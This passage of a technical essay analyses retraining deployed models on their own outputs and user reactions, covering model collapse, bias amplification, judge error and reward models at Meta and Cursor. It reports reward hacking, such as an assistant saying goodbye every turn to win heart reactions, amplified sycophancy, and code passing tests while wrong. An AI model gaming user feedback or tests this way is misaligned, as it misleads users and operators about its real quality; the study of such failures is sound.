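If the operator keeps all old data, the current model already matches the pool, so only the new fresh data can change it. Each round multiplies the error by 1 − r/N, where *r* is the amount of fresh data added and *N* is the new size of the pool. Each batch therefore has less effect as the pool grows. With constant additions, the error falls in proportion to t⁻ˢ, where *t* is the number of rounds and *s* is the fresh share of each addition. At s = 0.2, halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds. At the same *s*, if the initial pool is as large as one round's additions, 66% of the error remains after ten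 rounds and 11% after about 100,000.

Keeping old data slows the correction here but prevented collapse for Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two analyses concern different errors. With unlimited samples, the only error is the one the first model started with, and old generated data preserves it. The TinyStories models started from good data, but each round introduced new sampling errors, which the old data diluted.

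Discarding old data can let errors build up over rounds of retraining. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), each round used only fresh samples and output from the current model. When fresh samples made up 10% of the data, errors accumulated and the generated distribution kept spreading out.

The analysis by Turgeman and Tirer includes both kinds of error, and its condition for convergence matches Hardt's for accumulating pools. If less than half of each new batch is generated, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data. If more than half is generated, the old generated samples dominate and the error falls at Hardt's slower rate. Halving the mean squared error then takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is generated, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%.

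Labels that separate real from generated data therefore matter most when most of the data is generated. In a pool of a million samples where 90% to 95% of each batch is generated, the real samples alone would be equivalent, in terms of accuracy, to about a thousand times as many independent samples as the whole pool. These results support keeping old human-written data and discarding old generated data. They don't account for any benefit from having a judge pick the better outputs.

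### Why rare requests can disappear

Hardt's formulas hold only if every relevant context stays in the data. With unlimited samples they all do, because even the rarest request turns up. Suppose instead that 1% of customers ask about customs refunds, and the company trains on 100 randomly chosen conversations. The chance that none of them is about customs refunds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If fifty request types are this rare, then on average about eighteen of them will be missing from each sample.

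A larger sample can still miss requests, though they will tend to be rarer ones. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, a request that makes up 0.01% of traffic has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. Failures on rare requests barely change overall scores. If the worker failed at every customs refund, its resolution rate would fall by at most one percentage point.

If the next sample comes entirely from the model, a request type that the model never produces cannot return. In a simple model with a fixed list of possible outputs, Shumailov and colleagues show that repeated sampling must eventually leave only one of them. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) gives the expected number of rounds until this happens as proportional to the sample size times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. For 10,000 samples spread evenly over fifty request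 types, total collapse would take tens of thousands of rounds, or centuries of weekly updates, though rare types in a less even distribution can vanish in the first week.

Fresh data can bring a lost request type back. If 20 of the 100 conversations are fresh, at least one concerns customs refunds in about 18% of rounds, so the type returns after five or six rounds on average. This assumes that customers with customs problems still write in. Real language models also seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, and a worker may have learned about customs in pre-training, so the product may still handle customs requests even if one week's sample contains none. The risk of losing that ability is greater if each round continues from the previous weights, because the effects of many weeks of training without a request type can accumulate.

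### When a skew stays bounded

Bias amplification has a different mechanism. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates it with photographs of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to distinguish the two. A model that always picks the most likely label classifies them all as nurses, and its labels make the next training set more skewed. If it instead samples labels at the rates in its training data, it classifies two thirds of them as nurses and the skew stays the same.

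Suppose that in each round people label *m* new examples and the model labels *k*. Let δ be the calibration error, the most by which a model's output can be more skewed than its training data. If δ does not grow as the data set does, the model's skew never exceeds the original skew by more than

(m + k)/m × δ.

The formula comes from balancing the two sources. If the training data has an excess skew of *B*, the model's labels have a skew of at most *B* + δ. The skew in the data stops changing when *B* = k(*B* + δ)/(m + k), which gives *B* = kδ/m, and adding the model's own δ gives the bound. With δ at 2 percentage points and 80% of new labels coming from the model, the skew can grow by at most 10 points.

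This bound is reassuring only if δ is small. In an image classification test where half the pictures showed dogs, the predicted share of dogs rose by only 0.8 points when the model labelled 80% of the new data. In a second test, the model labelled people in photographs of activities such as cooking, where about 70% of the people were women. The initial model already predicted women 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points and the bound was useless. After 16 rounds, the predicted share of women reached 97%, and it reached 95% even when people labelled half of the new examples.

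For text, the method of generation affects how much a model degrades. Taori and Hashimoto retrained GPT-2 on a growing set of sentence completions and counted quotation marks in its output as a sign of repetition. The set began with 20,000 human-written examples, and the model wrote 80% of those added in each round. With sampling, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the likeliest text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the bound allows. Shumailov and colleagues also used beam search, which may have worsened the decline they found. Beam search cannot be the whole explanation, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues used sampling and still saw decline when they replaced old data.

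### The fairness-collapse experiments

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether bias grows before general ability declines. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then had the model write synthetic biographies, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process for five rounds. They ran the experiment in two ways, starting each round either from the model trained on human-written biographies or from the previous round's checkpoint.

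The team generated text in two ways. For continuations, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, about 52% of the text. For few-shot generation, it received three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one.

The team measured bias by asking each model to choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. They compared accuracy on men's and women's biographies within each profession and combined the 28 differences into a root-mean-square gap. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. As a control, they repeatedly trained a model on the human-written biographies alone.

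| Training | Gender gap (points) | MMLU score (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained starting model | 13.2 | 42.1 | 16.1 |
| Control, four more rounds on human text | 12.6 | 34.6 | 12.0 |
| Restarting, continuations | 17.9 | 39.1 | 15.6 |
| Restarting, few-shot | 18.9 | 37.3 | 14.3 |
| Continuing, continuations | 19.4 | 32.1 | 10.6 |
| Continuing, few-shot | 13.5 | 24.6 | 11.3 |

The first round provides the best evidence for an early warning. In all four synthetic settings, the gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points, while the MMLU score fell by at most 1.6. The control's gap never rose above its starting value, so repeated training alone does not explain the increase.

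The falling perplexity is weaker evidence that the models were otherwise working well. The team computed it on each round's own training text, so it falls whenever that text becomes more predictable. The MMLU scores also combine the effect of training on continuations with forgetting or overfitting from continued training in general. After four rounds of training on continuations, the score was 33.8, almost the same as the 34.6 of the control trained on human-written text, so most of the decline is due to forgetting or overfitting.

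Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting partly mitigates the bias. The continuation results support this, but in the few-shot results the final gap was larger with restarting. The small gap in the last row is not encouraging, because the model's MMLU score there was 24.6%, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions. The figures for single professions also vary widely between rounds. With restarting and continuations, women's advantage among nurses fell from 49 points in round four to 12 in round five. All these results come from one small model and one data set.

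In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained a trait, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, into Qwen and Llama models and then retrained the models on their own output. When each cycle restarted from the original model and trained it on text from the previous cycle's model, traits mostly persisted or faded. With generated documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. Amplification in these experiments usually came with a loss of coherence, and one "lucky" model ended up producing mostly emojis.

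With preference learning, by contrast, traits grew over a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme, while most answers stayed coherent. The team repeatedly trained a model to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model, continuing from the last checkpoint each time. Restarting from the original model in each cycle almost eliminated the growth. The set-up assumes that users consistently prefer the newest model's answers, which may not hold in a real product.

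The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified only if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, a threshold that would miss a slow drift. They also studied traits they had planted, whereas the gender associations were already in the human-written biographies. The riskiest combination for an operator appears to be preference learning on user feedback and weights that carry over from round to round.

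### Which support logs count as fresh

A language model learns to predict an output from a context, and Hardt's fresh share applies only to the output. When the company trains the worker to write replies, the customer's message is the context and the reply is the output. If the worker wrote every reply in the log, its fresh share is zero, even if customers wrote half the words. The biography continuations had the same flaw. People wrote about 48% of the text, but only the openings, so there was no human text to correct how the model finished them.

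Counting customers' words as fresh data can make a company greatly underestimate the error that remains. If staff write 5% of the replies without the worker's help, then by Hardt's first formula about 60% of the worker's original error remains after ten rounds. A company that counted customers' words and assumed a fresh share of 50% would expect only 0.1% to remain. The formula also applies separately to each kind of request. If staff answer only the difficult cases, the easy ones have no fresh replies, whatever the overall fresh share.

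Other records are partly fresh:

- A customer's first message is fresh evidence of what customers ask, which is useful for the router. But earlier versions of the system influenced who still writes in.
- Later messages respond to the worker, and they may quote or paste its replies. The company can search for exact copies in its own logs, though it would miss paraphrases.
- When staff edit the worker's draft, their corrections are fresh. The sentences they leave alone may be good, or may just be good enough to send.
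- A record that the refund arrived is a stable signal, but attaching it to a generated reply does not make the wording fresh. It can help a judge decide which replies to keep.

Text that customers paste from an outside assistant such as ChatGPT is fresh in the sense that the platform's own models did not write it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another's data. In its analysis, a model can train entirely on generated data without collapsing if the data traces back only to stable sources. The TinyStories experiments are an example, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories. Text from an outside assistant could therefore help keep the platform's models from collapsing, but it would also pull them towards that assistant's habits and mistakes. The assistant would no longer be an independent source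 if its developer trained it on the platform's replies.

Turgeman and Tirer note that nobody can yet reliably detect generated text after the fact, so it is easiest to label when the platform logs it. The company could also send a small random share of every request type to staff who write replies without seeing a draft. For requests too rare to turn up that way, *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that reverses the roles in the support logs. The system generates the questions, and a strong, verified source answers them. Each new model restarts from the same base and trains on all the verified answers so far. On the support platform, staff could answer generated questions about customs refunds in weeks when no customer asks one.

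## Deciding which interactions become training data

The formulas for recycled data leave out the judge, which in most products keeps only a small part of what the model produces. The judge's selection can add information that the text lacks. If the judge keeps a reply only when the refund arrived afterward, the worker can learn something about refunds even though it wrote every word. If the judge keeps the wrong replies, the worker learns to repeat its failures.

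### Four kinds of judge

A check of the true outcome compares the result with something outside the conversation, such as a payment record or software tests. This kind of check comes closest to a stable signal. In self-training with verified outcomes, the model makes many attempts and trains only on those that pass the check.

The user's stated verdict, such as a thumbs-down or "that's wrong", is easy to read but scarce.

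The model can grade its own answer in every interaction at almost no cost. It can reread the answer and assess it, or answer the same question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. However, the weaknesses that caused a mistake may also keep the model from detecting it.

The last option is a separate model that selects interactions based on the user's reaction. If the operator keeps this model frozen, training the worker cannot change the selection criteria, but the worker may still learn to write replies that users thank it for, which is a form of reward hacking.

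*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks used for reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule that compared final answers rejected 10.4% of correct solutions and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct solutions and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Elsewhere, with some exceptions, answer-matching rules also erred mostly by rejecting good work, and language model judges by accepting bad work.

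### The WebShop experiments

Kongsilp compared all four kinds of judge in one training loop, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The study covers 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. Each day the agent attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night the loop trained the agent's adapter on the attempts the judge had accepted, called lessons, and on recent lessons from earlier days.

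Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the 0.6B agent had to find and buy a product matching a request. Regular exams on 50 held-out tasks were scored from 0 to 100. An attempt that earned less than half the possible reward counted as a failure.

Another small Qwen3 model, the reader, classified users' reactions. It was given the request and the reaction, but not the agent's work. Kongsilp built three versions. The label-trained reader was trained on satisfaction labels from an existing set of chats, and the teacher-trained reader on the judgments of a much larger model. The two-question reader first determined whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and then whether that verdict was favourable.

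| Judge | Simulated user | Mean score on day 14 | Standard deviation across lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| Stated verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 | 23.1 |
| Model's own opinion | Plain | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| Model's own opinion, given the user's words | Plain | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| No learning | Plain | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Label-trained reader | Plain | 39.7 | 21.3 |
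| Teacher-trained reader | Lifelike | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| Two-question reader | Lifelike | 45.1 | 25.3 |

Each row averages five lives, or four where the model's own opinion was used without the user's words. The plain user gave a fixed response to each outcome or stayed silent. The lifelike user also gave up politely, answered vaguely or moved on without comment.

Self-judging worked at first. By day 7 the self-judging agents averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, but by day 14 each of these lives had fallen below its day-7 score. Five more self-judging lives, all with the user's words, ran for a year. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A single year-long life judged by the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 after its second week. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, two of which froze earlier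 learning, but none prevented the decline.

The teacher-trained reader produced two good lives, which ended at 55 and 57, and three that collapsed to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In each collapsed life, the reader had mistaken one to three attempts for successes when the shopper had politely given up. In one case, the agent bought nothing and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, but the reader gave the attempt the maximum score.

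On recorded reactions, the two-question reader mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the teacher-trained reader. Four of its five lives were at 53 to 60 on day 14, while the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The comparison somewhat favors the two-question reader because Kongsilp designed it after seeing the earlier collapses, and its labelling guide contains an example almost identical to one of the give-ups that caused them.

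Across the 97 two-week lives that learned anything, a higher share of failures among the lessons went with a lower final score (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation was −0.61 without the lives judged by the true outcome. The relationship is partly circular, because an agent that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the agents started with similar skill. Of the 20 lives that used a reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and that one had never learned anything.

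However, WebShop tests a narrow skill. Before training, the agent bought something in only 19% of exam tasks. After training with the true outcome as judge, it bought something in 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. It had mainly learned to press the buy button, which the collapsed agents had stopped doing. More complex skills may not disappear so suddenly.

The judges were also simplified versions of published methods, and a larger model might judge itself better. With every judge except the true outcome, the agent got retries after rejected attempts and was trained on the resulting preference pairs, so the differences in the table may not come from the judging alone.

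### The contamination formula

A judge's error rates do not by themselves determine how many bad lessons it lets in. Let *s* be the share of attempts that succeed, *a* the share of successes that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of failures that it accepts. The share of bad lessons is then

c = f(1 − s) / [a s + f(1 − s)].

Suppose the support platform's judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. If the worker succeeds in 300 of 1,000 conversations, the judge accepts 270 successes and 70 failures, so about 21% of the accepted conversations are failures. If the worker succeeds in only 100, the judge accepts 90 successes and 90 failures, so half are failures. At a success rate of 5%, the share rises to 68%. As the model gets worse, failures therefore make up more of its own training data, even if the judge is as accurate as before.

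Rearranging the formula shows that the ratio of bad lessons to good ones equals the ratio of failures to successes, multiplied by f/a. A stricter judge therefore reduces contamination only if it cuts false acceptances by a larger proportion than true ones. A judge that accepts 9% of successes and 1% of failures leaves the same share of bad lessons as before, with a tenth of the data.

But contamination alone doesn't make a model worse. If a worker's success rate after each round exactly matched the share of good lessons in its training data, a worker that started at 10% would rise to 50% after one round, because half its lessons were good, and to 90% after the next. In this idealised case, the model improves whenever *a* is greater than *f*.

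In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same boundary for a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. They tested it by adding random errors to the test results used to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. Accuracy rose when *a* exceeded *f* and fell when *f* exceeded *a*. In the theory, which leaves out common safeguards against large changes to the model, random errors slow learning without lowering final accuracy.

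Another experiment with code tests also found a high tolerance for error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak test score of 0.892 when 5% of good programs failed and 5% of bad ones passed, and 0.869 when both rates were 30%. At 50%, where the reward carried no information, the peak was 0.781. Most of these figures come from single runs, and a peak score does not show any later decline.

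The WebShop collapses are compatible with these results because the reader's errors were not random. The simulated user gave up after half of the attempts in which the agent bought nothing, and never after a purchase that was at least partly right. Approving a give-up therefore often meant approving the failure to buy. The reader lives also had at most six lessons on the first night, so one mistake could dominate the training. Gupta and Joshi draw the same distinction in their survey, where random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can learn to trigger may stop progress or cause collapse.

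With self-judging, *a* and *f* change during training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on maths problems, treating the model's most common answer as correct. The accuracy of these labels fell steadily before performance dropped sharply. When the team removed the wrong labels, performance stayed stable, so those labels were probably the main cause of the drop.

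*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains how an error can spread from one problem to all of them. A change that pushes every answer the same way, such as a preference for a certain number, is rewarded on every problem, while a change that helps with one problem is rewarded only on that problem. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem. It then always agrees with itself, so *a* and *f* are both 1 and the judge no longer filters anything. Taking more votes does not help. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), the collapse came sooner when 16 or more answers were sampled per problem.

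### Do users know best?

Users know what they wanted and suffer the consequences of mistakes, which is a reasonable argument for trusting them over any automatic judge. The argument also assumes that users see what they got, and this premise is weak because their reactions can't reflect problems they don't know about.

Kongsilp tested this premise on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer cannot see. The lessons came from airline and retail conversations. The two-question reader generally interpreted the customers correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights and called the result perfect, although the agent had not done so.

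Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks completed by the 1.7B agents trained on these lessons fell from 23% to 4%. Agents trained on the true outcome also declined, from 23% to 13%, so the bad lessons cannot explain the whole drop. Each condition had only three lives, and the difference between the two conditions on day 30 was not statistically significant. The 0.6B agents with the reader declined less, from 21% to 15%.

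Customer reactions can be badly misleading, as the airline conversations show. Before any training, the reader accepted 6% of the successful airline conversations and 30% of the failed ones. The agents succeeded in roughly a quarter of the airline tasks, so by the contamination formula more than nine in ten accepted conversations would be failures. This is probably because the correct response to some airline requests is a refusal, which customers seldom call perfect. The sample was small, with 34 accepted conversations across all domains.

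Simulated customers may exaggerate the problem. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The people were polite in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for customers simulated by GPT-4o. Simulations also represent some groups less accurately than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of equal difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

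But human judgments show a similar mismatch. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) asked three people to rate 150 τ²-bench transcripts without telling them the outcomes. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. A judge based on these ratings would have accepted successful and failed conversations at about the same rate.

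The mismatch could mean that people were fooled or that the check was too strict. Zhou and colleagues point out that the database check can reject a valid alternative solution, and that a pass or fail cannot distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the two explanations. Simulated users of a web agent at first judged 56% of 800 failed tasks to be done. The figure fell by about half, to 27%, after they saw what had changed on the website.

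Some of the remaining disagreements came from errors in the checker, which required the agent to send an offer or message when the user had asked it only to prepare one. The user is the better source for what was requested, and the website or database is the better source for what actually changed.

A judge is therefore more reliable when it is given the task and the agent's actions as well as the conversation. In the study by Bodhwani and colleagues, 40.2% of a larger set of conversations had failed. When a model judged only how the conversation felt, 32.7% of the conversations it accepted had failed. For a model that was also given the task and the agent's actions, the figure was 20.0%. The contamination formula implies that the better-informed model was about 2.7 times as likely to accept a success as a failure, compared with 1.4 times for the other model. On the support platform, the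 company could give the judge the payment record and wait until the refund was due before accepting the conversation.

### Learning from what users say

A reaction can contain more than approval or disapproval. If a customer replies "I said size 9", the message shows which part of the answer was wrong and what the customer wanted. This kind of implicit feedback appears in ordinary conversations, so the operator doesn't have to ask for ratings.

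*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on a user's follow-up message without reducing it to a score. The method calculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its earlier answer if it had already seen that message. Training raises the probability of words that the message makes more likely and lowers the probability of those it makes less likely. For example, if a user complains that the answer should have been only yes or no, an opening such as "That depends" becomes less likely.

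One message can combine a correction, a personal preference and a new request. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) uses a frozen model to separate them. Corrections train the model's default behaviour if any valid answer would have to satisfy them. Optional refinements, such as adding an analogy from cooking, train a second adapter that learns when to suggest similar changes. Unrelated or unclear comments are not used for training. On the support platform, this could keep one shop's preference for informal replies from spreading to every other shop.

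Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on feedback from real chat logs. Including what users said, as well as whether they approved, improved performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Even a perfectly understood comment can only supply what the user knows, and all these methods rely on users not deliberately manipulating their ratings.

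### When software can check the result

A programming agent can run its code against tests, so training need not depend on a user's impression of the code. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of interaction as one of the main sources of data for self-improving models. Their definition allows a self-improving model to use an outside verifier, as long as the process needs no continuing human annotation.

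This answers the objection about missing information only where the tests cover what matters. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an automated search found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. In another study, incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on separate tasks rose by only 0.20. The incorrect solutions that passed did no measurable damage in that study and did not become more common over 800 training steps, but they would be more dangerous if a model learned to produce them deliberately.

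Checking only some labels can be enough. Wang and colleagues obtained true answers for 20% of their maths problems, using a small classifier to predict where a wrong self-generated label would distort training most. They also discarded labels that looked unreliable. This worked better than self-judging alone and came much closer to the results of training with all the true answers. In a preliminary test, correcting randomly chosen labels had not prevented collapse.

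A company can also save work by checking only what a cheaper judge has accepted. In the earlier example with a 10% success rate, the judge accepted 180 of 1,000 conversations. Staff who checked all 180 could remove the 90 bad lessons among them. If they checked a random half and discarded the failures they found, the share of bad lessons would fall from 50% to about 33%.

### Why clean lessons can still fail

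In Kongsilp's longer WebShop lives, the two-question reader kept out most failures, but the agents declined anyway. The four lives that had not collapsed scored 53 to 60 on day 14, 36 to 44 on day 30 and 9 to 22 on day 60. Only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. However, the reader accepted only 10% to 13% of their good attempts, so they received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the true outcome was used as the judge.

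The cause is unknown, but the agents may have overfitted to a few dozen examples. Each night's training used roughly the latest 40 to 50 lessons, so a lesson would stay in use for more than three weeks at two lessons a day, but only two or three nights at 20 a day. However, other agents had learned from even fewer lessons and kept their gains, though Kongsilp followed them for only two weeks. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would show whether scarcity alone can cause the decline.

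The accepted lessons can also be unbalanced, even when the judge is perfect. On τ²-bench, about three quarters of the lessons the true-outcome judge accepted came from airline tasks, where the agents succeeded more often, although there were more than twice as many retail practice tasks. The 1.7B agents improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 11% to 6% on retail tasks and from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which they never practised. The airline and retail changes are within the noise for exams this small, but telecom scores fell in all six lives judged by the true outcome, including those of the 0.6B agents.

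The same imbalance could develop on the support platform. Suppose refund and customs requests are equally common, and the worker succeeds at 60% of the first and 10% of the second. With a perfect judge, 86% of the interactions accepted for training would be refund requests. If this training raised the success rate on refunds to 70% and lowered the rate on customs to 5%, the refund share would grow to 93%. A judge that is stricter on hard cases adds to the imbalance. Gupta and Joshi cite one that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest.

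Overall scores may not reveal the narrowing. The same survey describes three models trained on self-generated rewards that together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. The company could set a quota of lessons for each type of request. But if the worker handles only five customs requests correctly in a week, the company can fill that quota only by repeating those five or adding replies written by staff.

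## Using user reactions as the reward

A judge that selects training data makes a yes-or-no decision about each interaction. In reinforcement learning, the operator can instead score each user's reaction and train the model to increase the average score. This score is an imperfect measure of how much a reply helped the user, because users react to what they notice, usually soon after the reply, and most never react.

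### From a reaction to a reward

Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a developer's next edit, is a simple case. The developer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

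0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The best policy is therefore to make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also takes the size of the suggestion into account.

The method needs on-policy data, so Cursor deployed a new Tab checkpoint and collected its data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same amount of typing, developers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). They gained mainly by having fewer bad suggestions to ignore. An acceptance doesn't prove that the code was right, since the developer accepts it before running it.

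### A good predictor can be a poor target

Reactions to chat replies are much scarcer, so operators train a reward model to predict them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with Love reactions, the heart emojis that users gave to about 0.1% of the Meta AI assistant's messages. For each of ten versions of the assistant, they averaged the reward model's scores on replies to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the versions' Love rates in live tests, but Meta had not trained any of the versions to raise the score.

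The team then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, each with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions. The versions differed only in the weight given to the Love reward, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
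| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight on Love sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

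The extra goodbyes are the obvious reward hack, but they probably explain little of the gain in hearts. Per 100,000 replies, the version with the highest weight produced about 2,080 more goodbyes than the baseline and received 28 more hearts. If each extra goodbye doubled the usual 0.1% chance of a heart, the goodbyes would account for about two of the 28. Much of the rest may have come from a more cheerful tone, which is harder to classify as a hack or an improvement. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, so training on it did little to make the assistant more accurate.

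### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

The model behind Meta's user-made characters went through many more rounds. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Their explicit goal was engagement, which they measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged with the product. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. An operator needs both measures because losing casual users can by itself raise depth.

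The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta also trained models to predict users' own reactions, but found them unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning:

- Users tended to withhold a thumbs-up from a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward favoured long answers over questions.
- They often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and thanks are common.
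- The share of positive reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.
- The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had already been before the latest reply.

Meta therefore used predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continued chatting only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies for the model to imitate.

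Seven of the eight launched versions raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, in different versions. Some of the improvement came from new features, such as letting characters generate images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9. Nie and colleagues caution that model updates do not explain all the growth in engagement over the period.

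Version 12 was the exception, with breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and depth down 2.9% in the live test. Before launching a version, Meta calculates how often a reward model scores the new version's replies above those of the previous version. This win rate was usually between 50% and 65%. For version 12, it was 70.7% on conversations from real users but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. Training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model scored highly but had too little data to score reliably.

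Meta has since kept win rates below 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and treats a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. Engagement rose again in versions 13 to 15, but the evidence for the exact ceiling is weak because it comes from one failure. Version 12 had also used too many emojis, and the changes Meta made to its annotation guidelines and data mix to correct this may have contributed to the recovery.

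### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

Meta's reward models predicted new preferences poorly until the team retrained them. The table gives the share of pairs in which the reward model agreed with the annotators, where guessing would score 50%. Annotators judged replies in existing conversations for the static pairs and chatted with the character themselves for the interactive pairs.

| New batch of preferences | Static, before retraining | Static, after | Interactive, before | Interactive, after |
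|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

For interactive chats, a reward model only one batch old was barely better than chance. Retraining the chat model probably caused part of this shift in preferences, because each new model writes different replies for people to compare. But Meta was also adding features and revising the questions it asked annotators, so the preferences would have changed somewhat anyway. The figures do not separate the two causes.

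In either case, a high score from an old reward model is weak evidence of improvement. The prompts also need to be recent. In an A/B test, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than one trained on prompts from earlier versions. The 3% cap on conversations from any one character is meant to keep a few popular characters from determining what the reward model learns to score as engaging.

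Correcting the reward model may not be enough to remove a bad habit. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute the increase to the model copying the style of the conversation histories in its prompts. In a continuously retrained product, those histories contain replies from earlier versions of the model, so a habit could pass from one round of training to the next even if nothing rewards it. Meta now edits the prompts as well.

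### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, learns mainly in simulated coding sessions and then from live users. SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed the product Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), but the model is still called Composer.

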